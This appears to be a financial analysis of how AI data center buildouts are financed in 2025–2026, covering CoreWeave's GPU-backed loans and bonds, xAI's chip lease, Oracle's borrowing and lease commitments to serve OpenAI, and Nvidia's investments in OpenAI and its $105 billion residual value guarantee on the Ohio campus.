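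CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. Its best evidence that they stay useful that long is the price customers pay for old chips. In November 2025, it said a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100 chips, a model Nvidia announced in 2022, at a price within 5 percent of the original. Defenders of long accounting periods also point out that chips too slow for training the largest models can still answer users' questions or run smaller models. Nvidia has said its customers' accounting periods of four to six years reflect how long they use the chips.

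The DDTL 5.5 loan runs for five years, while the contracts in the deal run for three. CoreWeave (2026) presented this gap as a sign of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. But the lenders also had CoreWeave's guarantee and were earning 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark.

The renewals make a three-year life look too short for chips bought in 2022 or 2023. They are weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026, because customers renewed during a shortage, when they had few alternatives to old chips. The first contracts for chips bought now will end around 2029 to 2031, probably when the supply of newer chips is much larger. Lenders could face falling rents and resale prices at the same time, since weak demand would cause both.

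### Late sites and loosened covenants

Construction delays can also put a loan against rented chips at risk before the chips are in use. In November 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a delay at a data center that another company was building for it. Fortune (2025) reported that the affected customer agreed to push back the delivery schedule and the contract's end date, so the contract kept its full value. CoreWeave also cut its 2025 capital spending forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion.

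The later schedule kept the total rent the same but delayed the payments, while the loan covenants still had their original dates. On December 31, 2025, CoreWeave and its lenders amended DDTL 3.0. According to Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026), they lowered the minimum cash balance to $100 million for certain months of 2026 and postponed the first tests of two covenants, one on debt service coverage and the other on how income from the customer contract compared with what the parties had expected.

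The lenders also allowed unlimited "equity cures" until October 28, 2026. An equity cure lets the parent fix a covenant breach by putting its own money into the subsidiary. For example, if the subsidiary were $20 million short of the required income, CoreWeave could send it $20 million. CoreWeave linked the changes to the new delivery schedule, iTiger reports.

Lenders in this case preferred to wait rather than force a default, which suggests that a missed date need not lead straight to a crisis. They had good reason to wait, because the customer still wanted the chips and the parent had promised to pay. They might be less patient if the customer were unsure whether it wanted the capacity.

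DDTL 4.0, signed three months later, includes terms for late sites. If a site has not met its delivery requirements by a specified date, repayment of the related debt can begin on a date set in the agreement, before repayment of the rest of the loan begins.

### CoreWeave's bonds in late 2026

CoreWeave also sells ordinary bonds, which have no claim on particular chips. Their prices fell sharply in mid-October 2026. The yield on bonds issued in April at 9.75 percent rose above 16 percent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) describes a similar fall in CoreWeave's June bonds. Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026) reports that a 2032 bond still yielded more than 16 percent on November 6.

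The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default rose to about 1,000 basis points, or about $1 million a year to protect $10 million of its debt. BNN Bloomberg equates this to a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. The true chance is probably lower, because the calculation treats the whole price as expected losses, although part of it compensates sellers for taking the risk.

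The 2025 construction delay probably had little to do with the decline. BNN Bloomberg attributes the decline, which came during a wider slump in technology shares, to doubts about whether the industry could sustain a boom built on debt. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes CoreWeave as an early warning for the AI trade. The delay's clearest effect was on the DDTL 3.0 covenants.

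Higher yields make it much more expensive for CoreWeave to sell new bonds, but don't raise the interest on those it has already sold. At 16 percent, $1 billion of bonds would cost $160 million a year in interest, compared with $97.5 million at 9.75 percent. In November CoreWeave said it did not intend to sell more unsecured parent-company debt at those higher yields through 2027.

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168 percent from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Customers had signed contracts for about $132.5 billion of future business. But net interest expense was $846 million, or 23 cents of every dollar of revenue, and CoreWeave lost $709 million. One analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, called the company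 "a structurally challenged business".

CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, to about $47.5 billion. The seven chip loans made up only $17.6 billion of this. The parent company owes most of the rest, and it receives rent from each deal only after that deal's lenders have taken their share. Its bondholders are therefore behind those lenders in the order of repayment, which helps explain why they want such high yields.

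Between June and September, the principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62 percent of that amount is outside the chip loans, so the parent company would have to repay roughly $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion without relying on the deals' protected accounts.

CoreWeave plans to get much of the money from customers. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months of its November earnings call. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes customers as becoming CoreWeave's key lender. For a developer, paying early reduces later bills but leaves it less cash to get through a delay.

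### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns some of its shares, including $2 billion worth that it bought in January 2026. Through April 2032, Nvidia must also buy capacity that CoreWeave has not sold to others, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025.

Nvidia's promise is meant to reduce the risk to lenders when a loan outlasts its customer contracts. If a customer leaves after three years and nobody replaces it, Nvidia may have to rent the chips. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes this kind of support as exactly what lenders want when they finance very large purchases of chips and buildings.

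The promise also makes a circular deal possible, since Nvidia could sell CoreWeave a chip and later pay to use it.

The $6.3 billion is small compared with CoreWeave's debts. Spread evenly over the term, it would be a little under $1 billion a year, or about 7 percent of the revenue CoreWeave expected for 2026. It could cover the loss of a few contracts, but not a general fall in demand.

### xAI rents chips from an SPV

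xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used a similar idea to equip Colossus 2, its data center in Tennessee. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that an SPV would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. The plan was to raise about $20 billion, with up to $12.5 billion of debt and about $7.5 billion from shareholders. Nvidia would put in as much as $2 billion of the shareholders' money.

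If Nvidia paid its full share and the SPV spent everything on Nvidia's products, a tenth of the purchase money would have come from Nvidia itself. The rest would have been new money from outside, so the deal was only partly circular.

In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for a first large purchase. The buyer was a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, an early backer of Elon Musk's companies, and Nvidia was one of the fund's investors. The fund was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment to lease to an xAI subsidiary. The financing covered about 65 percent of the cost, near the lower end of the range for CoreWeave's loans.

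CoreWeave owns its borrowing subsidiaries, guarantees most of their debts, and has many customers. At xAI, outside investors own the chips and lease them to xAI, which is a frontier developer. The lease lets xAI get chips without paying for them upfront or recording a conventional loan, but xAI owes rent for years whether or not it releases a model, and must also pay for upkeep, insurance and taxes. If xAI stopped paying, the investors would own a huge number of chips inside a data center that xAI runs, and would have to find someone else to use them.

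SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in February 2026. xAI now has a parent with other income, which should make it more likely to pay its rent. But a takeover does not by itself cancel a subsidiary's lease, and the chip owners can claim unpaid rent from SpaceX only if it guaranteed the rent or took on the lease.

### Outside money for Nvidia's customers

In August 2026 Nvidia and six large financial institutions launched platforms to finance computing equipment. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that the platforms are meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, who have not yet committed all of it. That target is about 17 times the combined limit of CoreWeave's seven loans. Nvidia has put the full cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at $50 billion to $60 billion, so $500 billion would pay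 for roughly 8 to 10 gigawatts.

The platforms would let Nvidia's customers buy chips without borrowing from Nvidia. This would make Nvidia's sales less circular, because outside investors would assess the risk and put up their own money. It would also spread the risk that the chips have a short life to more lenders, some of whom may know little about chips.

Hong links the plan to guidance issued in July 2026 by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required companies that package loans into securities to keep part of the risk, generally at least 5 percent, or $500 million on a $10 billion deal. Lawmakers wanted to stop firms from arranging bad loans and selling all of them to others.

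The SEC staff concluded that certain data center debt falls outside this rule. The law covers securities backed by financial assets that turn into cash on their own, such as mortgages, loans and leases, when investors depend mainly on that cash for payment. A data center company has to supply power, maintain equipment and keep its customers, so its bonds can resemble an operating company's debt. That reasoning seems harder to apply to debt backed by little more than chip leases.

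An arranger of exempt debt can sell the whole loan and keep none of the risk, though investors can demand that it keep some, and banks often hold part of what they arrange. Nvidia's incentive differs from the investors' because it earns its profit when it delivers the chips, while they may have to wait five years to learn whether the rent was enough to repay them.

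## Oracle's borrowing to build for OpenAI

Oracle, a hyperscaler that began as a database software company, has become one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle did not own enough data centers or chips to fill an order of that size, and its profits were too small to pay for them. It has sold bonds and shares to raise cash, and it rents the buildings from developers that have also borrowed heavily.

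### Who borrows to supply OpenAI

Oracle expects OpenAI's payments to cover the chips, the interest on its bonds and the rent it pays developers, who use that rent to repay the banks that financed construction. If OpenAI stops paying, Oracle still owes the developers, so the banks are in danger only if Oracle stops paying too.

One of these sites is Project Jupiter in New Mexico, part of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank launched in January 2025. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that about 20 banks lent some $18 billion for the site in 2025, and that Oracle's commitment to rent it helped the developers get the money. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), an attack on Oracle's credit ratings, describes OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". That description fits the Jupiter loans, since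 few banks would have lent so much against a promise from OpenAI alone.

Oracle's lease commitments last much longer than OpenAI's commitments to Oracle. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to May 31, 2026, gives terms of 15 to 19 years for leases that have not yet begun. If OpenAI leaves after five years, Oracle could owe rent for another ten years or more and would need a new customer for the space. Meta can leave Hyperion after four years, but its guarantee would then apply. Oracle warns that its leases typically do not match its customers' contracts, and that it may be unable to re-let the space on acceptable terms. It also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's borrowing, which was due in September 2026.

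### Oracle's accounts

The table combines figures from the annual report and Oracle (2026), the company's announcement of its results for the following quarter. The August lease figure comes from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The August debt figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), which cites CNBC. Dubitsky puts the debt higher, at $135 billion.

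| | Year to May 31, 2026 | Quarter to August 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.4 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Cash from operations | $32.0 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Capital spending | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$23.7 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Debt at the end | $129.5 billion | $125 billion |
| Leases signed but not begun | $260 billion | $288 billion |
| Backlog | $638 billion | $664 billion |

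Oracle's capital spending was $21.2 billion in the year to May 2025 and more than doubled the following year. The company expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027.

Oracle's cash from operations looks much stronger in the latest quarter, but $11.4 billion of it came from customers' prepayments. Without them, operations brought in about $11.7 billion, almost $17 billion less than capital spending. Oracle pays no bank interest on the prepayments, but it will collect less when it delivers the computing.

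Oracle's leases that have not yet begun total more than twice its recorded debt. Meta had $183 billion of such leases in March 2026, but its quarterly revenue is nearly as large as Oracle's annual revenue.

### How much of the backlog is OpenAI's

Oracle's backlog, formally called remaining performance obligations, is revenue that customers have contracted for but Oracle has not yet earned. Oracle announces the total without breaking it down by customer, and interactive investor's *ii view* could write only that the recent growth "is thought to include OpenAI".

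Dubitsky puts OpenAI's share of Oracle's $664 billion backlog at about 45 percent, or $299 billion. Dividing the reported $300 billion contract by the backlog gives almost exactly the same share, so the figure is probably a calculation from press reports rather than separate evidence. The true share is lower if OpenAI has already used some of the contract, and higher if it has ordered more since.

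According to Oracle's annual report, no customer accounted for as much as 10 percent of its revenue in the year to May 2026, so OpenAI paid it less than $6.7 billion that year. OpenAI's contract averages $60 billion a year, so nearly all of the money was still to come, but Oracle had already borrowed for some of the equipment.

Oracle depends on OpenAI less than it used to. OpenAI's contract made up about two thirds of Oracle's $455 billion backlog in September 2025, if the backlog already included the full contract. Other customers have signed since, including four that each committed more than $8 billion in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web.

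### From the share jump to the warning notice

In September 2025 Oracle reported that its backlog had grown by 359 percent in a year. Investors initially welcomed the news, and Oracle's shares rose about 36 percent in a day. The company sold $18 billion of bonds the same month.

In February 2026 Oracle set out to raise up to $50 billion during the year, and within days it had raised $25 billion from bonds and $5 billion from preferred shares that turn into ordinary shares in 2029. The interest rate on its 30-year bonds rose from 5.95 percent the previous September to 6.70 percent in February, which adds $37.5 million a year on the $5 billion of bonds it sold at the higher rate. Oracle raised the remaining $20 billion over the summer by selling ordinary shares on the stock market, which added no fixed obligations.

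S&P cut Oracle's rating in July from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, according to 虎嗅网's *消失”的万亿债务* (2026). The immediate cost was small because most of Oracle's debt has a fixed rate. Another cut, to junk, could do far more harm because many insurers and pension funds limit how much junk debt they hold. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of high-grade American debt, more than any other company outside finance. An investor interviewed by 虎嗅网 thought insurers would worry more about whether Oracle could still pay than about the junk label.

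The price of insurance against an Oracle default tells a similar story:

| Date | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Under $60,000 |
| August 2026 | About $203,000 |
| November 12, 2026 | About $300,000 |

If lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the November price implies a roughly 22 percent chance that Oracle defaults within five years. As with CoreWeave, the true chance is probably lower. Banks also buy this insurance to protect against losses on data center loans, which can push the price up even if their opinion of Oracle has not changed. *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (金融界, 2026) describes this hedging and the record price that Oracle's insurance reached in late October. Earlier that month, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a rush to buy protection on Oracle and CoreWeave.

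Some of the renewed worry was about construction in New Mexico. On September 10 Oracle's managers told analysts that the work was going well, though the company was still applying for an air permit. Two weeks later it emerged that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice. A force majeure clause lets a party put off its duties when something outside its control interferes. In this case, New Mexico's land commissioner had caused delays by rejecting part of the project's plans.

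The notice reserved Oracle's right to pay later but did not cancel the lease, and Oracle maintained that the project was on schedule. The market still reacted badly. Oracle bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar, and by November the Jupiter loans had fallen to about 90 cents, according to Dubitsky. Peck points out that the notice could reassure bond investors somewhat, because it showed that Oracle had a way to avoid paying rent on a building that had not been built. It was less reassuring for the banks that lent to the developer, because they were counting on that rent.

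### If OpenAI takes the capacity a year late

The consequences of a delay depend largely on who causes it. If a building is late, Oracle can argue that it owes no rent yet, and it can postpone buying the chips. OpenAI would presumably pay nothing, since it would have no computing capacity to use.

If a data center is ready before OpenAI wants it, Oracle still owes the landlord rent. Whether Oracle can then demand payment from OpenAI depends on a contract that neither company has published. Under a take-or-pay contract, OpenAI would have to pay Oracle, which would reduce its own cash. If OpenAI has the right to postpone, Oracle would have to cover the rent itself. The unpublished terms also determine how much the contract limits OpenAI's ability to act cautiously when doing so is costly.

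Other data center contracts offer limited guidance. 金融界 reports that one hedge fund turned down a deal because a party to it could leave if the project ran more than three months late, and that a lawyer had seen customers with a similar right after 180 days. Such clauses protect customers when the builder is late, so they would not help OpenAI if it wanted the computing later.

Oracle's own obligations are easier to estimate. The interest figure below comes from applying the rates in the annual report to each bond and loan, and the figure for new rent comes from spreading $288 billion over 17 years.

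| Payment | Approximate amount | During a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $6.3 billion a year | Due |
| Bonds and loans that mature | $8 billion a year on average until mid-2031 | Due, but Oracle can try to borrow again |
| Rent on leases already begun | $4.4 billion in the year to May 2027 | Due |
| Rent on the new leases | $17 billion a year once all have begun | Due from the start of each lease |
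| Power and equipment contracts | $5 billion a year | Mostly due |
| Ordinary dividends | $5.7 billion in the year to May 2026 | The board can cut them |
| New capital spending | Up to $70 billion in the year to May 2027, net of customers' contributions | Oracle can postpone part of it |

Consider a harsh case in which all the new leases have begun and the buildings earn nothing for a year, from OpenAI or anyone else. Oracle's existing business brought in $27.4 billion of cash in the year to May 2026, leaving out $4.6 billion of large prepayments. Interest would take $2.4 billion more than it did that year, the new rent $17 billion, and the power and equipment contracts $5 billion:

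27.4 − 2.4 − 17 − 5 = $3 billion

That would leave Oracle $5 billion short of the $8 billion it needs to repay maturing debt. Paying dividends and spending $6.9 billion a year on equipment, as it did before the boom, would bring the shortfall to nearly $18 billion. Oracle had $31.9 billion of cash and securities in May, so it could get through the year without new borrowing.

Oracle could do so only if it stopped building. If it kept up $70 billion of net capital spending, the shortfall before dividends would be about $75 billion, and it would have to raise most of that from worried investors. Oracle says it can adjust the timing of "certain discretionary capital expenditures" but gives no amount. At the end of May it had only $13.3 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for power, which suggests it could still have postponed much of its planned equipment buying. Soon afterward it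 signed another $19 billion of equipment commitments, which are included in the $5 billion a year above.

Oracle might also lose its spare $10 billion credit line just when it needed it. The line's main covenant requires Oracle's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation to be at least three times its net interest. In the year to May 2026 the ratio was about 8. An extra $17 billion of rent, plus higher interest, would cut it to about 2.3, or about 3.2 if the agreement lets Oracle add back the cost of paying staff in shares. Oracle could therefore breach the covenant while it still had plenty of cash.

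The chips would also age during the delay. Oracle spreads the cost of servers over six years, so $30 billion of idle chips would lose $5 billion of book value in a year. Oracle could rent them to someone else, but it would need a customer that wanted a very large amount of computing in that location at short notice.

### Oracle's case

Oracle argues that demand is strong enough to make the spending safe. According to 龙's summary in *甲骨文电话会*, Oracle told analysts on its September earnings call that customers were using 97.9 percent of its GPUs. It said it had renewed contracts or found new customers for all the GPUs whose contracts ended that quarter, at prices 20 percent higher than before, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. It also said it had delivered 850 megawatts of capacity in three months, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter.

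OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle has handed over six of the eight buildings. When doubts arose in February about a planned Nvidia investment in OpenAI, Oracle said the deal had "zero impact" on its financial relationship with OpenAI, according to Tech-ish's *OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle*. But OpenAI pays its bills partly with investors' money, so losing an investment would still leave it with less money to pay Oracle.

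Oracle's renewals are better evidence than CoreWeave's because they involve older chips and rising prices. But they happened during the same shortage, and they cover the small fleet Oracle owned four years ago. About half of its current equipment, by cost, arrived in the year to May 2026. Those chips will need new customers around the time OpenAI's contract ends.

Oracle has also moved some of the cost to its customers, who prepay for chips or supply their own. In June, The Next Web put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts at $75 billion. Over the summer, Oracle signed contracts worth more than $30 billion that required no extra capital from it. These arrangements are probably the strongest part of Oracle's case, because a customer that has paid for its own chips has a good reason to use the capacity it contracted for. Oracle has not announced how much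 of the $75 billion, if any, comes from OpenAI.

Oracle expects about half of its $664 billion backlog to become revenue within 36 months. That is about $332 billion, or an average of $111 billion a year, compared with total revenue of $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026. Oracle forecasts revenue of at least $90 billion in the current year, which would be a good start, but revenue in later years depends far more on OpenAI.

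It is less clear whether the contract can repay the spending. Press reports have linked it to about 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. At Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, with three quarters of that for equipment, the chips and other computing equipment would cost about $170 billion to $200 billion. That leaves $100 billion to $130 billion of the contract's $300 billion for everything else. Five years of rent would use about $38 billion of the remainder if OpenAI's share of the new leases matches its share of the backlog, or about $85 billion if all of the new leases are for OpenAI. The remainder would also have to cover power, staff and interest.

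On these numbers, OpenAI's payments would cover the chips, and Oracle could make a good profit if the sites open on time. With the higher estimates, Oracle might make nothing, and a year of rent on empty buildings would then mean a loss. Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told analysts that once such a project is running, almost all of its after-tax earnings before depreciation become free cash. That can be true for several years, until the chips need replacing.

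Dubitsky is much harsher. He calculates that Oracle's debts are 9.3 times its earnings, against a limit of about 3 for an investment-grade company, and thinks its rating is six steps too high. Recorded debt was about 4.3 times earnings in May, and leases already begun raise that to 5.6. Adding leases that have not begun makes Oracle look worse than it is, because the earnings figure includes nothing from those buildings. Even without those leases, Oracle has little room to absorb a shortfall, and its largest customer has yet to pay most of what it promised.

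## Nvidia's support for OpenAI, from a promised investment to a guarantee

OpenAI pays Oracle and its other suppliers partly with investors' money. Nvidia, which sells chips to those suppliers, is one of OpenAI's largest investors. In September 2025, Nvidia offered OpenAI money for each new gigawatt of computing that OpenAI deployed. Nvidia later bought OpenAI shares without that condition, and in August 2026 it guaranteed part of a 20-year lease. Unlike the share purchase, which gave OpenAI cash it never has to repay, the guarantee only helps OpenAI take on rent that its landlord would not have trusted it to pay alone.

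### Up to $100 billion, one gigawatt at a time

In the September 2025 letter of intent, OpenAI planned to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing part of the money with each gigawatt. If the stages were equal, each would be $10 billion.

Going by a later Nvidia estimate, a $10 billion stage would have covered only 21 to 28 percent of the company's sales for one gigawatt of data centers. In the blog post *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia estimated that filling 4.25 gigawatts would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, so it would have made $26 billion to $35 billion of gross profit on that gigawatt. The investment resembled a discount, except that Nvidia would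 also have received shares.

Nvidia's paying by the gigawatt would have rewarded OpenAI for building quickly. If OpenAI had paused its expansion, for safety or any other reason, it would have had to wait for the next $10 billion. But it could have held back a finished model without losing Nvidia's money, as long as it kept installing hardware.

A letter of intent usually binds neither side to the main deal. In December 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, acknowledged that Nvidia and OpenAI still had no final agreement, according to Fortune (2025).

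### The share purchase of early 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI instead announced a $110 billion funding round, in which Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion, alongside $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. Nvidia's investment was less than a third of the September maximum, but according to press reports at the time, it no longer depended on deployment milestones.

The money increases OpenAI's financial slack, since OpenAI could spend it on computing or use it to cover losses during a delay.

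Nvidia was also investing in many other companies, including Anthropic. Nvidia (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that it spent $42.4 billion on equity securities in the six months to July 26, 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier.

### The Ohio lease

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI agreed to rent the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus. Plans call for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment and 10 gigawatts of new power generation to supply it.

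Nvidia (2026) announced that it would support the first 4.25 gigawatts, with the option to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts later. It also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had put $1 billion into the developer a few months earlier. OpenAI therefore owns part of its landlord, and Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's chips, will too.

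Nvidia published the form of the guarantee with its quarterly filing. According to that document, the landlord agreed to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee. Meta could reassure Hyperion's lenders with its own promise, but OpenAI does not have an investment-grade credit rating. In return for the guarantee, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI computing equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions.

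SB Energy plans to build the part that Nvidia is supporting in nine phases and open the first in 2028. Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when the lease on that phase begins. Its exposure grows as more phases open and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity is available, so it should pay little or nothing under the lease in 2026 or 2027.

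Each guarantee lasts up to 20 years. It ends early if OpenAI terminates the lease as its terms allow, gives the landlord an acceptable bank guarantee, or reaches a certain credit rating. Nvidia withheld the required rating from the published version.

### What would make Nvidia pay

Nvidia owes the guaranteed sum only if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or fails to pay costs due under the lease and misses the deadlines for catching up. SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so, and the building must be ready for use.

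Nvidia then gets time to check the default, and must pay certain costs in the meantime. It can take over the lease itself or through another company, let the lease end, or have SB Energy either look for a new tenant or sell the building. It can also delay the choice for up to a year if it keeps paying the costs that fall due.

The tenant is an OpenAI subsidiary, and a parent company has guaranteed all of its obligations. While SB Energy seeks payment from Nvidia, it must also claim against the parent and any insurance, and whatever it collects reduces Nvidia's maximum liability.

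Press accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that it covers lease and power payments. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* reports that it covers the value of the buildings, not what OpenAI owes.

The filings support parts of both accounts. Nvidia first disclosed the deal in a Form 8-K, the notice that American companies file after an important event. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes its description of the payment, which amounts to:

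Nvidia's payment = guaranteed minimum value of the lease − amount recovered from a new lease or a sale

If the landlord recovers more than the minimum, Nvidia pays nothing. This makes the deal a residual value guarantee, as The Next Web reports, which is also Nvidia's title for it. The minimum value comes from a schedule that the companies agreed in advance, based on data center, power and transmission costs, not from an estimate of what the building would fetch. Nvidia describes its support as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments", which is close to Axios' version.

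Nvidia has promised that SB Energy will end up with at least a set amount if OpenAI defaults, not that Nvidia will pay OpenAI's rent every month for 20 years. Nvidia may also pay some of the rent while it decides what to do. It capped its total liability for the 4.25 gigawatts at $105 billion, excluding some interim costs it may have to pay.

### An example of a default

Nvidia withheld the schedule of minimum values and the detailed formula, so the amounts in this example are hypothetical. Suppose SB Energy finishes one of the nine data centers and its guaranteed minimum starts at $12 billion, roughly a ninth of the cap. OpenAI pays rent for five years, and the minimum falls to $9 billion. OpenAI then runs out of money and stops paying.

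SB Energy tells Nvidia about the missed rent. Nvidia could pay it on OpenAI's behalf and keep the lease alive, but decides not to. Once the deadlines pass and SB Energy is ready to end the lease, Nvidia asks it to find another tenant. Demand for AI computing has weakened, and the best available lease is worth $6 billion. Nvidia owes $9 billion − $6 billion = $3 billion.

| What SB Energy recovers | Nvidia's payment |
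|---|---|
| A new lease worth $10 billion | $0 |
| A new lease worth $6 billion | $3 billion |
| A sale for $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Nothing | $9 billion |

If Nvidia took over the lease instead, it would owe no shortfall, but it would have to pay 15 more years of rent or find someone else to pay it. That might be cheaper if it had another customer who wanted the space.

OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays under the guarantee. In this example the promise would be worth little, because OpenAI has run out of money. It would be worth more if OpenAI had missed payments during a temporary cash shortage and later recovered.

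In a much worse case, OpenAI would leave all nine data centers when the minimum values added up to the full $105 billion, and SB Energy would recover 60 percent of that. Nvidia would owe the remaining $42 billion. It earned $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, so it could pay that today. But by the time of a default, its profits might be much lower, since OpenAI would have stopped buying chips.

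### Little help with a delay

Nvidia's guarantee protects the landlord and its lenders. If OpenAI delayed a model and wanted to use only half the campus for six months, it would still owe the full rent. Unlike Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, Nvidia's does not come with a right to leave.

OpenAI could ask SB Energy for easier terms, but the two companies have promised not to change the lease without Nvidia's written consent. Nvidia might agree to avoid a default. But it also earns money when OpenAI fills the campus with chips, so a pause would not always be in its interest.

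If OpenAI runs short of cash and misses rent, Nvidia may pay it, which could keep OpenAI in the buildings for a while. Nvidia does not have to do this, and OpenAI would have to repay the money. The guarantee includes a clause that covers OpenAI leaving the lease early, so the lease probably allows it to. The companies have not published the conditions, which could affect OpenAI's ability to delay more than the $105 billion cap does.

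### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In late July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the Ohio campus. Nvidia was also considering a separate plan to finance up to $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. According to BTW Media, the guarantee would have supported the lease and construction debt but not the chips.

Investors disliked the news. Nvidia's shares had fallen 4.5 percent by late morning on July 27, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), and the price of insurance against an Nvidia default reached a record that month. Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion, so shareholders had lost roughly $225 billion, nearly as much as the whole reported guarantee.

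That is a very large reaction if the guarantee was the only concern. With a 20 percent chance of default and half the money recovered, the expected loss on $250 billion would be $25 billion. Investors may have worried more about the chip financing, or about why such an important customer needed so much help. Part of the fall may have been unrelated to OpenAI.

The signed guarantee was $145 billion smaller. Hong traces the figure from about $250 billion to under $120 billion and then $105 billion. Most of the reduction came from covering less of the campus:

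| | Capacity covered | Maximum guarantee | Per gigawatt of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in July | 8 gigawatts | About $250 billion | About $31 billion |
| Signed in August | 4.25 gigawatts | $105 billion | About $25 billion |

At the July rate, 4.25 gigawatts would have cost $133 billion. The smaller area accounts for about $117 billion of the fall, and the lower amount per gigawatt accounts for the other $28 billion. If Nvidia supports the rest of the campus at the August rate, its maximum liability will rise to about $198 billion. Nvidia does not have to support the rest, so the smaller deal still lets it see how OpenAI's business develops before deciding.

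### How the support comes back as sales

Suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI $1 for shares, and OpenAI uses the dollar to pay Oracle for computing. On the earlier estimate of Oracle's costs, about 57 to 67 cents of the dollar would go toward chips and other computing equipment. The rest would go to landlords, power companies, lenders and Oracle's other costs. If Nvidia supplied all of the equipment, it would keep 43 to 50 cents as gross profit, and it would also own the OpenAI shares.

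The guarantee requires no initial payment from Nvidia. SB Energy can borrow more easily to build the campus because lenders have Nvidia's promise, and OpenAI then needs Nvidia chips to fill it. Each dollar of the $105 billion guarantee supports roughly $1.40 to $1.90 of chip sales per generation, and OpenAI may replace the equipment several times over 20 years. The guarantee does not cover the chips, which must be paid for separately.

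Nvidia could make money on the campus even after a default. One generation of equipment would bring it $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than the cap on the guarantee. This holds only if OpenAI or an outside lender has paid for the chips. If Nvidia had also lent OpenAI the money for them, as it reportedly considered in July, it could lose both the loan and the guarantee payment.

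Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It compares the guarantee to reserving scarce components from its suppliers and argues that another customer could use the campus if OpenAI left.

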